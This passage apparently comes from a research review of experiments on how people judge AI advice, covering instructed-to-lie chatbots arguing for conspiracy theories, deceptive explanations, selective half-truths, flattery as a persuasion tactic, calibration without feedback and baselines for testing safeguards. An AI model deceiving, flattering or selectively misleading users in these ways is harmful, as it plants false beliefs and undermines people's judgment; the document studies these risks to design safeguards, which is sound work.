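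The average shifts in the first experiment were equal, but belief moved by 40 points or more in 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory and 7% of those who heard the case for it. Costello and colleagues found that debunking also produced more of these large shifts in the fourth experiment, and they suggest that truth may have an advantage in the most consequential changes of mind. Part of the difference could come from the scale, however, because someone who starts above 60 cannot rise by 40 points and someone who starts below 40 cannot fall by 40. Since the average starting belief was 55, more people probably had room for a large fall than for a large rise.

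The fourth experiment also asked people to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they would be to share it. After the AI argued against the theory, the share of people who would post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. When the AI argued for the theory, the share who would post in support rose by at most 9 points with any model, and none of the increases was statistically significant. The difference persisted among people whose own beliefs had not moved towards the AI's side.

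Costello and colleagues think people may be more careful about what they say in public because sharing falsehoods can damage their reputation. If so, asking users whether they would defend a conclusion in front of others might work as a safeguard. But posting a conspiracy theory can be embarrassing even if it is true, so people may have been avoiding embarrassment rather than judging whether the theory was true. Researchers could test this with conspiracies that really happened, such as the CIA's secret drug experiments in the 1950s.

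Correcting the false claims worked well, at least in the short run. After the misleading conversations, participants read that the AI might have invented evidence, then talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o that rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief dropped by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below its level before the misleading conversations. One participant in the second experiment thought the government might be spraying chemicals from planes to control people's behavior. Their confidence rose from 49% to 99% after the misleading conversation, then fell to 10% after the correction. Learning that the evidence was invented is a good reason to return to 49%, and the rebuttal may have given good reasons to go lower, but someone who just agrees with whichever AI spoke last would also change their confidence in this way.

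### An earlier test of deceptive explanations

In *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (2024), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had 1,192 Americans rate either news headlines or trivia statements from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). After each rating, participants saw an AI's verdict and could revise their rating. About half of the verdicts were deliberately wrong. Some participants saw only the verdict, while others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, a much weaker model than those in the conspiracy experiments.

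A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points. For trivia, verdicts alone had large effects, and adding explanations had no detectable further effect.

Deceptive explanations for headlines also changed ratings more than honest ones did. This suggests a negative truth advantage, but the difference may again come from the baseline problem. Someone who already rates a true headline 4 out of 5 can move only 1 point towards an honest AI, but 3 points towards a deceptive one. The comparison also counted all changes in ratings, including moves away from the AI's verdict.

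*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the headline experiment, reports that belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower after logically invalid deceptive explanations than after valid ones. This is the experiment's most relevant result for independent judgment. The researchers labelled an explanation valid if its truth would guarantee the AI's verdict. For example, GPT-3 defended a false headline about Planned Parenthood announcing an event called "Abort-a-Palooza" by saying that the organization had announced a bus tour. That explanation is invalid because a bus tour could take place without any such event.

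This suggests that people notice some logical gaps, but the evidence is weak. People were not detectably better at resisting invalid explanations than valid ones when the AI argued that a true headline was false, or in the trivia task. Each headline also had only one deceptive explanation, so the valid and invalid explanations belonged to different headlines, and people may have found some headlines harder to believe. Testing a valid and an invalid explanation for the same headline, like the yacht pair, would have avoided this problem.

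The trivia answer key also seems to contain a mistake. One example in the 2024 paper marks as true the statement that a plane's black box is black, and labels as deceptive an explanation that it is bright orange. Black boxes are orange, so anyone persuaded by that explanation became better informed.

### Half-truths and selective evidence

An AI can mislead people without making false claims. In the quarter of misleading conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the conspiracy theory rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment by Costello and colleagues and by 11.5 in the second. Most of the AI's claims were true even when it had permission to lie. It could pick out suspicious facts and leave out their innocent explanations, which checking each claim separately wouldn't catch.

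*Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?* (Yeo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example close to Nadia's question. A model arguing about the sale of cultured meat cited a scientific study to claim an 82–87% reduction in greenhouse gas emissions, but did not mention that such reductions are not yet technically feasible. In the paper's experiment with 602 people, manipulating information and exploiting uncertainty were among the most effective strategies, especially when used against a person's existing view. Ten other people thought aloud while reading such messages. They often distrusted particular details but still accepted the overall story, so a user who seems skeptical of a statistic may still believe the conclusion it was meant to support.

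Half-truths are also harder to score than lies. Researchers can list the facts a fair account would have included, then test whether participants ask about them. They could also compare the selective account with a fuller one that reaches the same conclusion but admits the problems. If the selective account is just as persuasive, people are probably not noticing the omissions.

### Misleading people about a moral question

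None of these experiments planted a subtle error in a philosophical argument. Researchers may not know which moral conclusion is wrong, but they could still tell the AI to make a flawed argument. For example, it could give Nadia the invalid version of her argument, in which the premises cover only factory farms but the conclusion condemns all meat. Other participants would get a valid argument for the same conclusion, and further groups would get either a valid or a flawed argument that eating meat is acceptable.

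The equivalent of the truth advantage would be how much further the valid arguments move people than the flawed ones do. Averaging over both conclusions would keep people's existing views on meat from deciding the result.

A live conversation makes this harder, because the AI may repair its own argument. If Nadia asks about meat from small farms, a capable model might add a premise about all farms that makes the argument valid. The check on the AI would have to confirm that the flaw survived the whole conversation. Fixed texts avoid this problem, but they prevent users from asking questions, which is one of the best ways to find a flaw.

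### Do warned participants behave normally?

Participants usually know the information they receive may be wrong. The consent form in the conspiracy experiments said the information might be inaccurate. Liu and colleagues told quiz takers that their partner's input "may or may not be helpful". Chatbots often carry similar warnings in small print, but people are probably more suspicious when they read a consent form at the start of an experiment.

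Such warnings can have large effects. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), an AI tried to change the political views of 3,208 Americans. A short warning that AI can have instructions to persuade and may selectively present one side reduced the change in their views by 48%. Telling some participants which side the AI would take made no detectable further difference. If a consent form works the same way, a stress test could make people look about twice as resistant as they are in daily life.

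This warning, like the invented stern one, may have made people harder to persuade without making them better judges. The issues had reasonable arguments on both sides, and the AI nearly always argued against the participant's starting view. Overall trust in AI did not fall significantly, but people could still trust AI in general while ignoring a good argument in that particular conversation.

These tests may also make people look less resistant than they are, because participants weren't allowed to look up doubtful claims, which is one of people's main defenses. Liu and colleagues banned web searches. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) did not let participants leave the browser window, in case they discovered that the charities in the experiment didn't exist.

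Researchers could measure the effect of the consent form by randomly varying its wording, within what an ethics board allows. They can also ask participants whether and when they suspected the AI, but must wait until the end because asking earlier would act as another warning.

### The ethics of deceiving participants

Researchers who run a stress test deliberately risk leaving people with false beliefs, so they have to limit the possible harm. Akbulut and colleagues studied 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, some of whom talked to an AI that was secretly steering them towards a policy, investment or food supplement. The team considers it indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment, so they invented the investment funds and supplements and kept the sums of money small. These precautions make the test less realistic, because people may be more careful with their savings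 or their health than with a few dollars.

Researchers also need to test whether debriefing works. Danry and colleagues told participants at the end that some of the AI's feedback had been deceptive, but a general statement like that can leave people unsure which beliefs to give up. Akbulut and colleagues used a video, a text and a compulsory quiz to make sure people understood. The conspiracy experiments went further by correcting particular false claims and measuring belief again. But the AI's arguments for one theory had also raised belief in theories the conversation never mentioned, and correcting only the AI's claims might not undo that increase.

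On a moral question, where the researchers can't tell Nadia the right answer, they can still tell her that a random draw chose the AI's side, show her any flaw they planted, and give her the best case for the other side. Asking her for a new rating right after she learns of the random draw would serve as the coin-toss test of deference. If her agreement drops only when she sees the flaw, she had probably been relying on the argument and had missed the mistake. The conspiracy experiments asked for a new rating only after both the disclosure and the rebuttal, so they can't separate the effect of one from the effect of the other.

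## Do people learn from experience that an assistant is unreliable?

Participants in the conspiracy experiments talked to a misleading AI about a single theory, so they had little chance to learn that it was unreliable. People who use the same chatbot every day might notice that it is often wrong and stop listening to it, in which case they would have less need of a safeguard. Psychologists call it calibration when people rely more on an adviser that is usually right and less on one that is usually wrong.

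### The judge-adviser method

Researchers have long studied advice by having a participant, the "judge", answer a question, see an adviser's answer and then answer again. According to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, they first used human advisers and later AI ones. The question often asks for a number, such as the year in which the Suez Canal opened. How far the judge moves towards the adviser then serves as a measure of trust:

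weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

In *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000), Yaniv and Kleinberger found that advisers quickly acquire a reputation, and that a good one may be easier to lose than to gain. They also found that people give advice less weight than their own opinion. The weight is how far a person moves toward the advice, as a fraction of the gap between the advice and their first answer. If Nadia guesses 1850, the adviser says 1870 and she changes her answer to 1855, the weight is 0.25.

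### Five conversations with the same assistant

In November 2026, Jones and colleagues published four preregistered experiments that used this method with chatbots. Participants answered 30 questions with two options each and rated their confidence. One question was whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone in a canoe takes a rock out of the canoe and puts it in the pool. (It falls.)

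Participants then discussed five of the questions with an assistant and answered them again. The researchers told the assistant which answer to defend and allowed it to lie. Depending on the participant, it defended the right answer always, half the time or never in the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, so the researchers could see how its record had affected its influence.

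In the first experiment, 123 students found out the right answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, which they had been very unsure about, they adopted the assistant's answer 95% of the time if it had always been right until then, 80% if it had been right half the time and 61% if it had always been wrong. Even 61% was well above the roughly 40% that the researchers would expect from people changing their answers by chance. In the second experiment, 128 students never found out the right answers, and the corresponding figures were 90%, 88% and 89%.

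The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to receive this feedback or not. The fifth question was now the one that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the assistant argued for the wrong answer. Some students had no conversations and only saw messages stating which answer was correct. The table shows how many gave up their correct answer:

| | Assistant had always been right | Assistant had always been wrong |
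| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Bare answer, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Bare answer, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row was at least as persuasive as one that had been right four times (48% versus 38%), though the difference could easily be chance. By a rough calculation, a good record could have added up to 10 points to the assistant's influence without feedback, compared with the 46 points it added with feedback.

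Feedback taught students which assistant to trust, but it didn't help them judge what it told them. Among students whose assistant had always been right, 67% of those who had received feedback believed its first falsehood, compared with 38% of those who had not. Deferring to an adviser with a perfect record is reasonable, but it fails when the adviser makes a mistake, which is when users most need their own judgment.

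Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI starts high and is lost rather than gained. In their fourth experiment, an assistant with a perfect record was not significantly more persuasive in the fifth conversation than in the first. But the gap between 67% and 38% suggests that a good record can increase trust too, at least when people are confident in their own answer.

### Bare answers and human advisers

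In the third experiment, conversations persuaded 42% of the students and bare answers only 17%. But when students received feedback, a good record made both more persuasive, with no clear sign that it helped conversations more. So students may have learned how often the assistant's answers were right without forming a relationship with it.

In the fourth experiment, 263 American adults took advice from either GPT-5 or another participant, and always received feedback. They ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65%, including conversations in which they had agreed with the adviser from the start. Among people who disagreed with their adviser in the first conversation, the AI persuaded 83% and the humans 50%. By the fifth conversation, an AI that had always been right persuaded 90%, compared with 55% for one that had been right half the time. For human advisers the figures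 were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The human advisers were ordinary participants defending whichever answer the researchers had assigned them, and their explanations were often poor, so the comparison doesn't show that people trust an AI more than a knowledgeable person. Even when defending the right answer, the human advisers said something false in 35% of conversations (one claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall), compared with about 5% for GPT-5. Someone who hears a bad explanation for a right answer may reasonably give the adviser little credit for it.

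### Who resisted the falsehoods

Jones and colleagues measured the truth advantage by pooling the conversations in which the AI's record could not explain the result. The AI persuaded 81% of people who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth and 71% when it argued for a falsehood. The advantage was about 1 percentage point for people who began 50% confident in their answer and about 17 points for those who began 90% confident. Confidence made people much harder to persuade if they were right, but made little difference if they were wrong. Perhaps the confident people who were right knew something they could test the AI's arguments against.

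When people saw answers without arguments, true answers had no advantage over false ones, even among confident people, so hearing the arguments for the falsehoods seems to have made them less persuasive. This is partly because the AI sometimes stopped defending a falsehood partway through. With those conversations excluded, the overall advantage of truth fell just short of significance but was more strongly linked to confidence. An AI may also argue better for answers it would have given anyway, which are usually the true ones.

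In the third experiment, students who received no feedback often resisted falsehoods in the first four conversations. When they disagreed with the assistant, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. Yet they trusted it no less in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students were sure enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

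The researchers also had a language model label the tactics used in each conversation. When the AI's first message contained flattery, its odds of success were about 2.5 times as high, after adjusting for how the participant had opened the conversation. The researchers didn't randomly assign flattery, so it may not have caused the difference. People who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade, and the AI's success rate was about 4 points lower for each standard deviation increase on that scale. People who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were no better at resisting persuasion.

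### How people can learn without feedback

In older experiments, people learned which advisers to trust without being told the right answers. In Pescetelli and Yeung's *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2021), 46 people judged which of two briefly shown boxes contained more dots. Two computer-generated advisers were right 80% of the time and two were right 60% of the time. Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half heard nothing. Over about 100 encounters with each adviser, the more accurate ones had more influence in both groups.

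People can do this by noticing how often an adviser agrees with them. Suppose there are two possible answers, the judge is right with probability a and the adviser with probability b, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement rate = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

A judge who is right 70% of the time agrees with the better advisers 62% of the time and with the worse ones 54%. Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people also take their own confidence into account, so they lose more trust in an adviser who contradicts them when they feel sure of their answer.

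Jones and colleagues removed this clue by choosing the first four questions so that each participant had confidently answered two correctly and two incorrectly. If a is 0.5, the formula gives an agreement rate of 50% for every adviser, however good or bad. The assistant agreed with every participant on exactly two of the four questions. Participants could not use their confidence to judge the assistant either, because they had been about as sure of their wrong answers as of their right ones.

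Participants without feedback could judge the assistant only by what it said, and in these experiments they did not learn to distrust it after four conversations' worth of bad arguments. People might still learn without feedback in other situations. For example, a nurse who asks a chatbot about nursing will probably catch some of its mistakes, and may then trust it less on other subjects.

Conversation may make learning harder in other ways. An adviser who dates the signing of the US constitution to 1450 clearly doesn't know the answer, but neither answer to a two-choice question looks that absurd. A chatbot can also give reasons for an answer that seems implausible, while an adviser who gives only a number can't.

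*Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* (Jaquiery and Yeung, 2024) shows how easily people can fail to learn which adviser is more accurate, even without conversation. Participants got to know two advisers and then chose which one to consult. In a dots task without feedback, they chose the more accurate adviser 57% of the time after 60 trials with each. In a task about whether historical events happened before or after a given date, they had only 15 trials with each adviser. They then chose the more accurate one 67% of the time with feedback and 45% without it, which is no clear preference. Participants were right only 59% of the time on their own in the date task, so by the formula, their agreement rates with the two advisers would have differed by about 4 points, too little to notice in 15 questions.

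Agreement also misleads people when an adviser shares the judge's mistakes. In another experiment, Pescetelli and Yeung varied advisers' accuracy and agreement separately. Without feedback, participants rated the advisers who agreed with them as more competent. Accuracy had no detectable effect on the ratings, though it had a small effect on whose advice participants followed.

Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, gave participants a computer model's advice as they predicted whether speed daters would want to meet again. Participants relied on the model more if it had agreed with them on the cases they felt sure about. Once the researchers revealed the model's overall accuracy, participants mostly used that instead to decide how much to rely on it.

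### Trick questions and short conversations

Jones and colleagues chose questions that people find misleading. In a trial run, students got 47% of them right, slightly worse than guessing. In the experiments, 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People are probably better at judging an assistant on subjects where their confidence is a better guide to whether they are right.

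Everyone in the fourth experiment received feedback, so the evidence about what happens without it also comes entirely from students at one American university. Nobody earned money for correct answers. The five conversations were in one session, and in the first experiment they lasted little more than a minute on average. Months of use would give people many more chances to notice mistakes. But the instructions told participants to think critically, so they may have been unusually careful, as in other stress tests.

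### When the right answer never comes

On moral questions, users are nearly always in the position of the students without feedback. Nadia, for example, will never get a message telling her whether eating meat is wrong. The earlier finding that AdviceAI's useless advice did not detectably reduce its influence on moral dilemmas suggests that even an obviously bad record may not deter people.

Howell suggested checking a moral adviser by testing it on familiar questions before trusting it on less familiar ones. This is much like judging advisers by whether they agree with one's confident answers, and it has the same weakness. The test works if Nadia's confident moral views are mostly right and the chatbot's mistakes are independent of hers. If the chatbot shares her mistakes or adapts its answers to her views, it will pass anyway.

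She can still get feedback on parts of an argument. Someone can show her that a conclusion doesn't follow, a quotation is wrong or a claim about farming is out of date. This would help her learn how far to trust the chatbot's logic and facts, but the lesson may not carry over to its moral judgment. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) warn that even for ordinary predictions, feedback about an AI's performance on one dataset can be an unreliable guide to its performance on another.

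### Testing for calibration

Telling participants the right answer after every question may make them look much better calibrated than they would be in daily life. A test of a safeguard should therefore include people who receive feedback and people who don't. *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022) describes a third arrangement, in which participants received feedback on their own and a computer program's predictions in the first part of the experiment, but not in the second, where they could earn a bonus. This design can show whether people keep using what they learned after the feedback stops.

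The final questions should include both right and wrong advice from each assistant. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, the final advice was always wrong, so following it could only make people's answers worse, even when the assistant had earned their trust. With both kinds of advice, researchers can test whether a safeguard helps people rely more on the better assistant and whether it helps them notice that assistant's mistakes.

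For moral questions, researchers could vary the quality of the arguments instead of the truth of the answers. One group would discuss several questions with an assistant that argues well, and another would discuss the same questions with one that makes subtle reasoning errors. Both groups would then get the same recommendation on a new question, with no argument for it. If they followed it equally often, the errors would not have taught the second group to trust the assistant less. Running the test with and without a safeguard would show whether the safeguard helps people learn that an assistant is unreliable when nobody points out its errors.

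## What must a safeguard be compared with?

Suppose a company reports that users of its new safeguard answered 80% of questions correctly, up from 60% before they saw the chatbot's answers. The safeguard may still have done harm, because the same users might have scored 84% with the chatbot but without the safeguard. If the chatbot was right 90% of the time, they would have scored 90% by accepting all its answers. And if the safeguard did help, it may have been only because users spent longer on each question.

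A trial can rule out these possibilities by comparing users of the safeguard with:

- people who answer without any AI;
- people who use the same AI without the safeguard;
- the score from always accepting the AI's answer, which researchers can calculate without recruiting anyone;
- people who use the AI with a sham feature, which takes as long as the safeguard but gives no help with judging.

### When the AI's error rate decides the result

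Many safeguards make people less inclined to accept the AI's answer. This helps when the AI is wrong and hurts when it is right, as in this invented example:

| | Users correct when the AI is right | Users correct when the AI is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI without safeguard | 90% | 30% |
| AI with safeguard | 84% | 48% |

The overall result depends on how often the AI is right:

| AI is right on | No AI | AI without safeguard | AI with safeguard | Always accepting |
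| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% of questions | 60% | 60% | 66% | 50% |
| 75% of questions | 60% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 90% of questions | 60% | 84% | 80% | 90% |

The safeguard costs 6 points when the AI is right and gains 18 when it is wrong. It raises the total only if the AI's error rate is above a break-even point:

break-even error rate = loss when right / (loss when right + gain when wrong)

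Here that is 6 / (6 + 18), or 25%. A stress test in which the AI is wrong half the time would make this safeguard look good, even if the safeguard lowered accuracy with a chatbot that errs on one question in ten. The safeguard slightly improves discernment, but it also makes users stricter, as the stern warning does. On questions with two possible answers, d' rises from 0.76 to 0.94.

Researchers should therefore report the two cases separately, so readers can work out the total for the AI they use. The calculation is approximate, because people may trust an AI more after seeing it get many answers right.

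### What people would have done without AI

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven questions that each tend to produce a particular mistake. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In the first experiment, 121 people answered alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o in a chat window. Hidden instructions made the model give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation. People who answered alone got 45.8% of the questions right. Those who could consult the model got 71.0% right when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong.

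People opened the chat on just over half the questions. When they did, they followed 93% of accurate answers and 80% of faulty ones. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answers with minimal scrutiny.

The 80% figure overstates the AI's influence, because its faulty answers were mistakes people tend to make anyway. Someone who thinks the ball costs 10 cents and then sees the AI give the same answer counts as having followed it. People without AI got 54% of the questions wrong, and access to a faulty AI raised that by 14 percentage points. If the AI affected only the questions on which people opened the chat, it turned a right answer into a wrong one on about 27 of every 100 such questions. That is a large effect, but about a third of the 80% figure, and estimating it required the group without AI.

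Assuming people would use the AI the same way whatever its accuracy, having access to it would be better than having no AI if it answered more than about 36% of the questions correctly. If it answered more than about 52% correctly, people would have done better to accept every answer than to use it as they did, partly because they so often left the chat closed.

### Time pressure and rewards

In a second experiment with 485 people, Shaw and Nave gave some participants only 30 seconds per question. They conclude that an accurate AI buffers the effects of time pressure. People with an accurate AI did score higher than people without one, but in the pooled data from all their experiments, time pressure lowered accuracy by 13.5 points in both groups. The drop was about 9 points among people who opened the chat at least twice. But these people had chosen to use the AI, trusted AI more than the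 others and enjoyed effortful thinking less, so they may also have coped differently with time pressure.

In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| | No AI | Accurate AI | Faulty AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No rewards or feedback | 42% | 69% | 31% |
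| Rewards and feedback | 64% | 81% | 46% |

People who got rewards and feedback rejected 42% of the faulty answers they saw, compared with 20% for the others. This seems to be because they got better at the questions in general, rather than at resisting a faulty AI in particular. Someone who has worked out that the ball costs 5 cents will reject 10 cents whether or not an AI suggests it. Rewards and feedback raised accuracy by 22 points when people worked without AI and by 15 points when they had the faulty AI. The faulty AI lowered accuracy by about 12 points without rewards and feedback and by about 19 points with them, though that increase could easily be chance.

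The figures without AI are rough, because each participant answered only one question without it. Still, this comparison gives no sign that the rewards and feedback protected people from the AI. Counting only rejected falsehoods would have made it seem that they did.

### The willingness to say "I don't know"

Most of these experiments require participants to answer, but often the best judgment is that they don't know enough to do so. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people who could always decline to answer. The researchers chose six questions about visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, because their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got them wrong.

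In some groups, people earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table shows how often people declined:

| Experiment | No AI | AI available |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1a: live AI | 36% | 6% |
| 1b: prerecorded AI answers | 44% | 3% |
| 2: no payment | 17% | 1% |
| 2: payment | 21% | 2% |
| 3: no payment | 32% | 2% |
| 3: payment, with reminders | 41% | 8% |
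| 4: AI answer always shown, no payment | 35% | 1% |
| 4: AI answer always shown, payment | 39% | 7% |

Without payment, people with access to the AI got 9% of the questions right, compared with 28% for people without it. In the second experiment, people with access were also much more confident (76 out of 100, compared with 30). Since they answered more questions but got fewer right, the AI must have replaced some answers they would have got right, as well as answering questions they would have left blank.

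When people had access to the AI, payment made them consult it a little less and answer more accurately. Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that the AI would weaken the effect of payment on declining, but found no sign of this in any of the three experiments that tested it.

Another useful baseline is always answering "I don't know", which takes no knowledge of films and would have lost nothing under the payment rule. By a rough calculation, people in the third experiment lost half a cent per question without AI and 6 cents with it, so even those without AI did slightly worse than this baseline.

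Asking people about their confidence may have changed their behavior. In the second experiment, the only one that asked for a confidence rating after each question, people without AI declined to answer much less often than in the others. Marcoccia and colleagues suspected that the ratings encouraged guessing, so they dropped them from the later experiments.

The researchers argue that the fall in "I don't know" answers can't be sensible delegation, because the AI was nearly always wrong. But the participants may have had little reason to expect that. Someone whose chatbot is usually right about films could reasonably accept a plausible answer about a uniform. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether a usually correct AI has the same effect. If it does, giving an answer instead of saying "I don't know" would often make people more accurate.

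The experiments also didn't compare the AI's answer with one from another source. People might also have stopped declining to answer if they had seen a stranger's guess, so the experiments don't show how much of the effect is due to the answer coming from an AI.

### Always accepting the AI's answer

People working with an AI often do worse than the AI alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) study scalable oversight, or how people can check AI systems more capable than themselves. In *Confirmation Bias*, they compared people using each of two safeguards with the AI alone.

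In their first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave a probability for each answer, talked to GPT-3.5 and then gave their probabilities again. They knew that the AI was usually but not always right. It had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Half the participants also saw AI-written arguments for both answers before the conversation.

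Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71% after the conversation, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the AI's original answers.

The arguments for both sides made people move less towards the AI's answer. Recchia and colleagues measured this in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. People who saw the arguments moved by 1.07 on average, and those who didn't moved by 1.60. Someone who started at 50% would move to about 74% with the arguments and 83% without them.

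Seeing both arguments made people more accurate when the AI was wrong, although the researchers had not planned this analysis. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly (73% with the arguments and 69% without). Only the group without arguments scored significantly below the AI, but this does not show that the arguments helped, because one result can be significant and the other not even when the two groups hardly differ. Comparing the groups directly tests this, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out either no benefit or a benefit of several percentage points.

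The group without arguments also gave probabilities that were closer to the truth on average, probably because they were more confident in an AI that was usually right. The same confidence would have made their probabilities less accurate if the AI had usually been wrong.

### Research that makes people more confident

The second experiment gave 106 freelancers much more time. Each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then did about 20 minutes of online research. To help them check the answer, half of them also received a list of AI-written questions to investigate. For one Lojban question, for example, the list included a suggestion to look up the words for "cry" and "scream".

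| | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4 alone | 75% |
| GPT-4's answer and research | 74% |
| GPT-4's answer, research and suggested questions | 73% |
| Research without AI | 73% |

The suggested questions did not help, and hours of research left people no more accurate than if they had accepted GPT-4's answers immediately. Experts thought that only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a layperson in a useful direction. Since both groups aimed for the same amount of research, time spent on a poor suggestion could leave less time for a participant's own better ideas.

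The last row averages the scores of only ten people, who were not assigned at random and whose scores varied widely. Two scored about 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Seeing the AI's answer may move the accuracy of both good and bad researchers towards the AI's own, but a sample of ten can't establish this.

Researching a question online made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor information that supports what one already believes. Another possible explanation is that GPT-4 erred on questions where the online information is misleading. To distinguish between these explanations, a study could have a large group do the same research without first seeing GPT-4's answers. If their confidence in the same wrong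 answers also rose, confirmation bias would not be the whole explanation.

### Answering what one knows and accepting the rest

Even beating the AI doesn't prove that people judged its answers well. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who talked to a language model did better on difficult questions than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data and suggest that people did better partly by answering questions themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the model's answer.

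Suppose a user knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions, and the AI is right on 70% of any group of questions. If she answers those 40 herself and accepts the AI's answers to the other 60, she gets 82 right, 12 more than the AI alone, without assessing any of its arguments. If the AI improves to 99%, the same strategy beats the AI alone by less than half a point.

The evidence that Bowman's participants did this is indirect. On factual exam questions, those who ended up with the right answer had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who ended up wrong. The gap was larger in a replication. Long conversations didn't seem to help, but people may have talked longer about harder questions. On a reading comprehension task, the number of messages made no detectable difference.

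A trial can still use this strategy as a baseline. If participants answer and rate their confidence before they see the AI's answer, researchers can calculate the score participants would have got by keeping their confident answers and accepting the AI's answers to all the other questions. A safeguard that raises scores above this baseline has probably helped people do more than divide the questions between themselves and the AI.

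Recchia and colleagues also cite a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, who found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The better of the two is therefore a demanding standard, and a safeguard that falls short of it may still improve on the AI without a safeguard.

### Two opposed advisers or one

Showing both sides looks more successful in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, by Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025). They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones, to judge whether claims about the disease were true. In 448 sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds. In another 448, a single copy argued for an answer the researchers had assigned at random.

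| | Correct before | Correct after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two opposed advisers | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| One adviser, random side | 61.4% | 60.0% |

The ten-point difference in final accuracy is partly due to the baseline, a single adviser that made people's judgments slightly worse. Two advisers improved them by about 7 points. Among people with mainstream views, the difference was 15 points, about half of it because the single adviser lowered their accuracy from 63% to 56%.

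An adviser that argues for a random side is wrong about half the time. Rahman and colleagues chose such an adviser as a fair comparison for a debate between a right and a wrong answer. It is a sensible baseline for an AI that may be deceptive, but most users consult chatbots that are meant to give the right answer and often do.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how accurate people would be with a more reliable single adviser. People were right in about 84% of the sessions in which the adviser defended the truth and 37% of those in which it defended a falsehood. If those rates stayed the same, an adviser that was right 70% of the time would leave people right about 70% of the time, which is how they did with two opposed advisers. With an adviser that was right 90% of the time, people would be right about 79% of the time.

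A further test could therefore let the single adviser choose its own side. Recchia and colleagues used such a baseline and knew of no published test in which people overseeing a modern frontier model had done better with an oversight method than with this type of adviser. The two teams also used different questions, models and kinds of debate, so the baseline may not fully explain why their results differ.

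### A sham feature that takes equal time

Medical researchers give some patients a pill without the active ingredient, because taking any pill can make people feel better. Safeguards need a similar comparison. The invented safeguard that asks users to name an argument's weakest premise also makes them stop and reread the argument. If the benefit comes from the pause, a short delay would work just as well.

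A safeguard with useless content could still improve users' answers substantially by slowing them down. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, people without AI got 47% of the questions right with unlimited time and 33% with a 30-second limit.

A sham version might ask users to name the argument's longest sentence. This would take about as much time and typing, but would not direct them to assess the argument's reasons. If users did equally well with both versions, the question about the weakest premise would have had no benefit beyond the pause. Researchers should check that both versions take the same time and that users find them equally plausible, because people who think a task is pointless may stop trying.

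The sham also can't replace the group that uses the AI without any extra feature. Looking for the longest sentence might distract people from the argument. A useless safeguard would then seem to help compared with the sham, even though users would do just as well without it.

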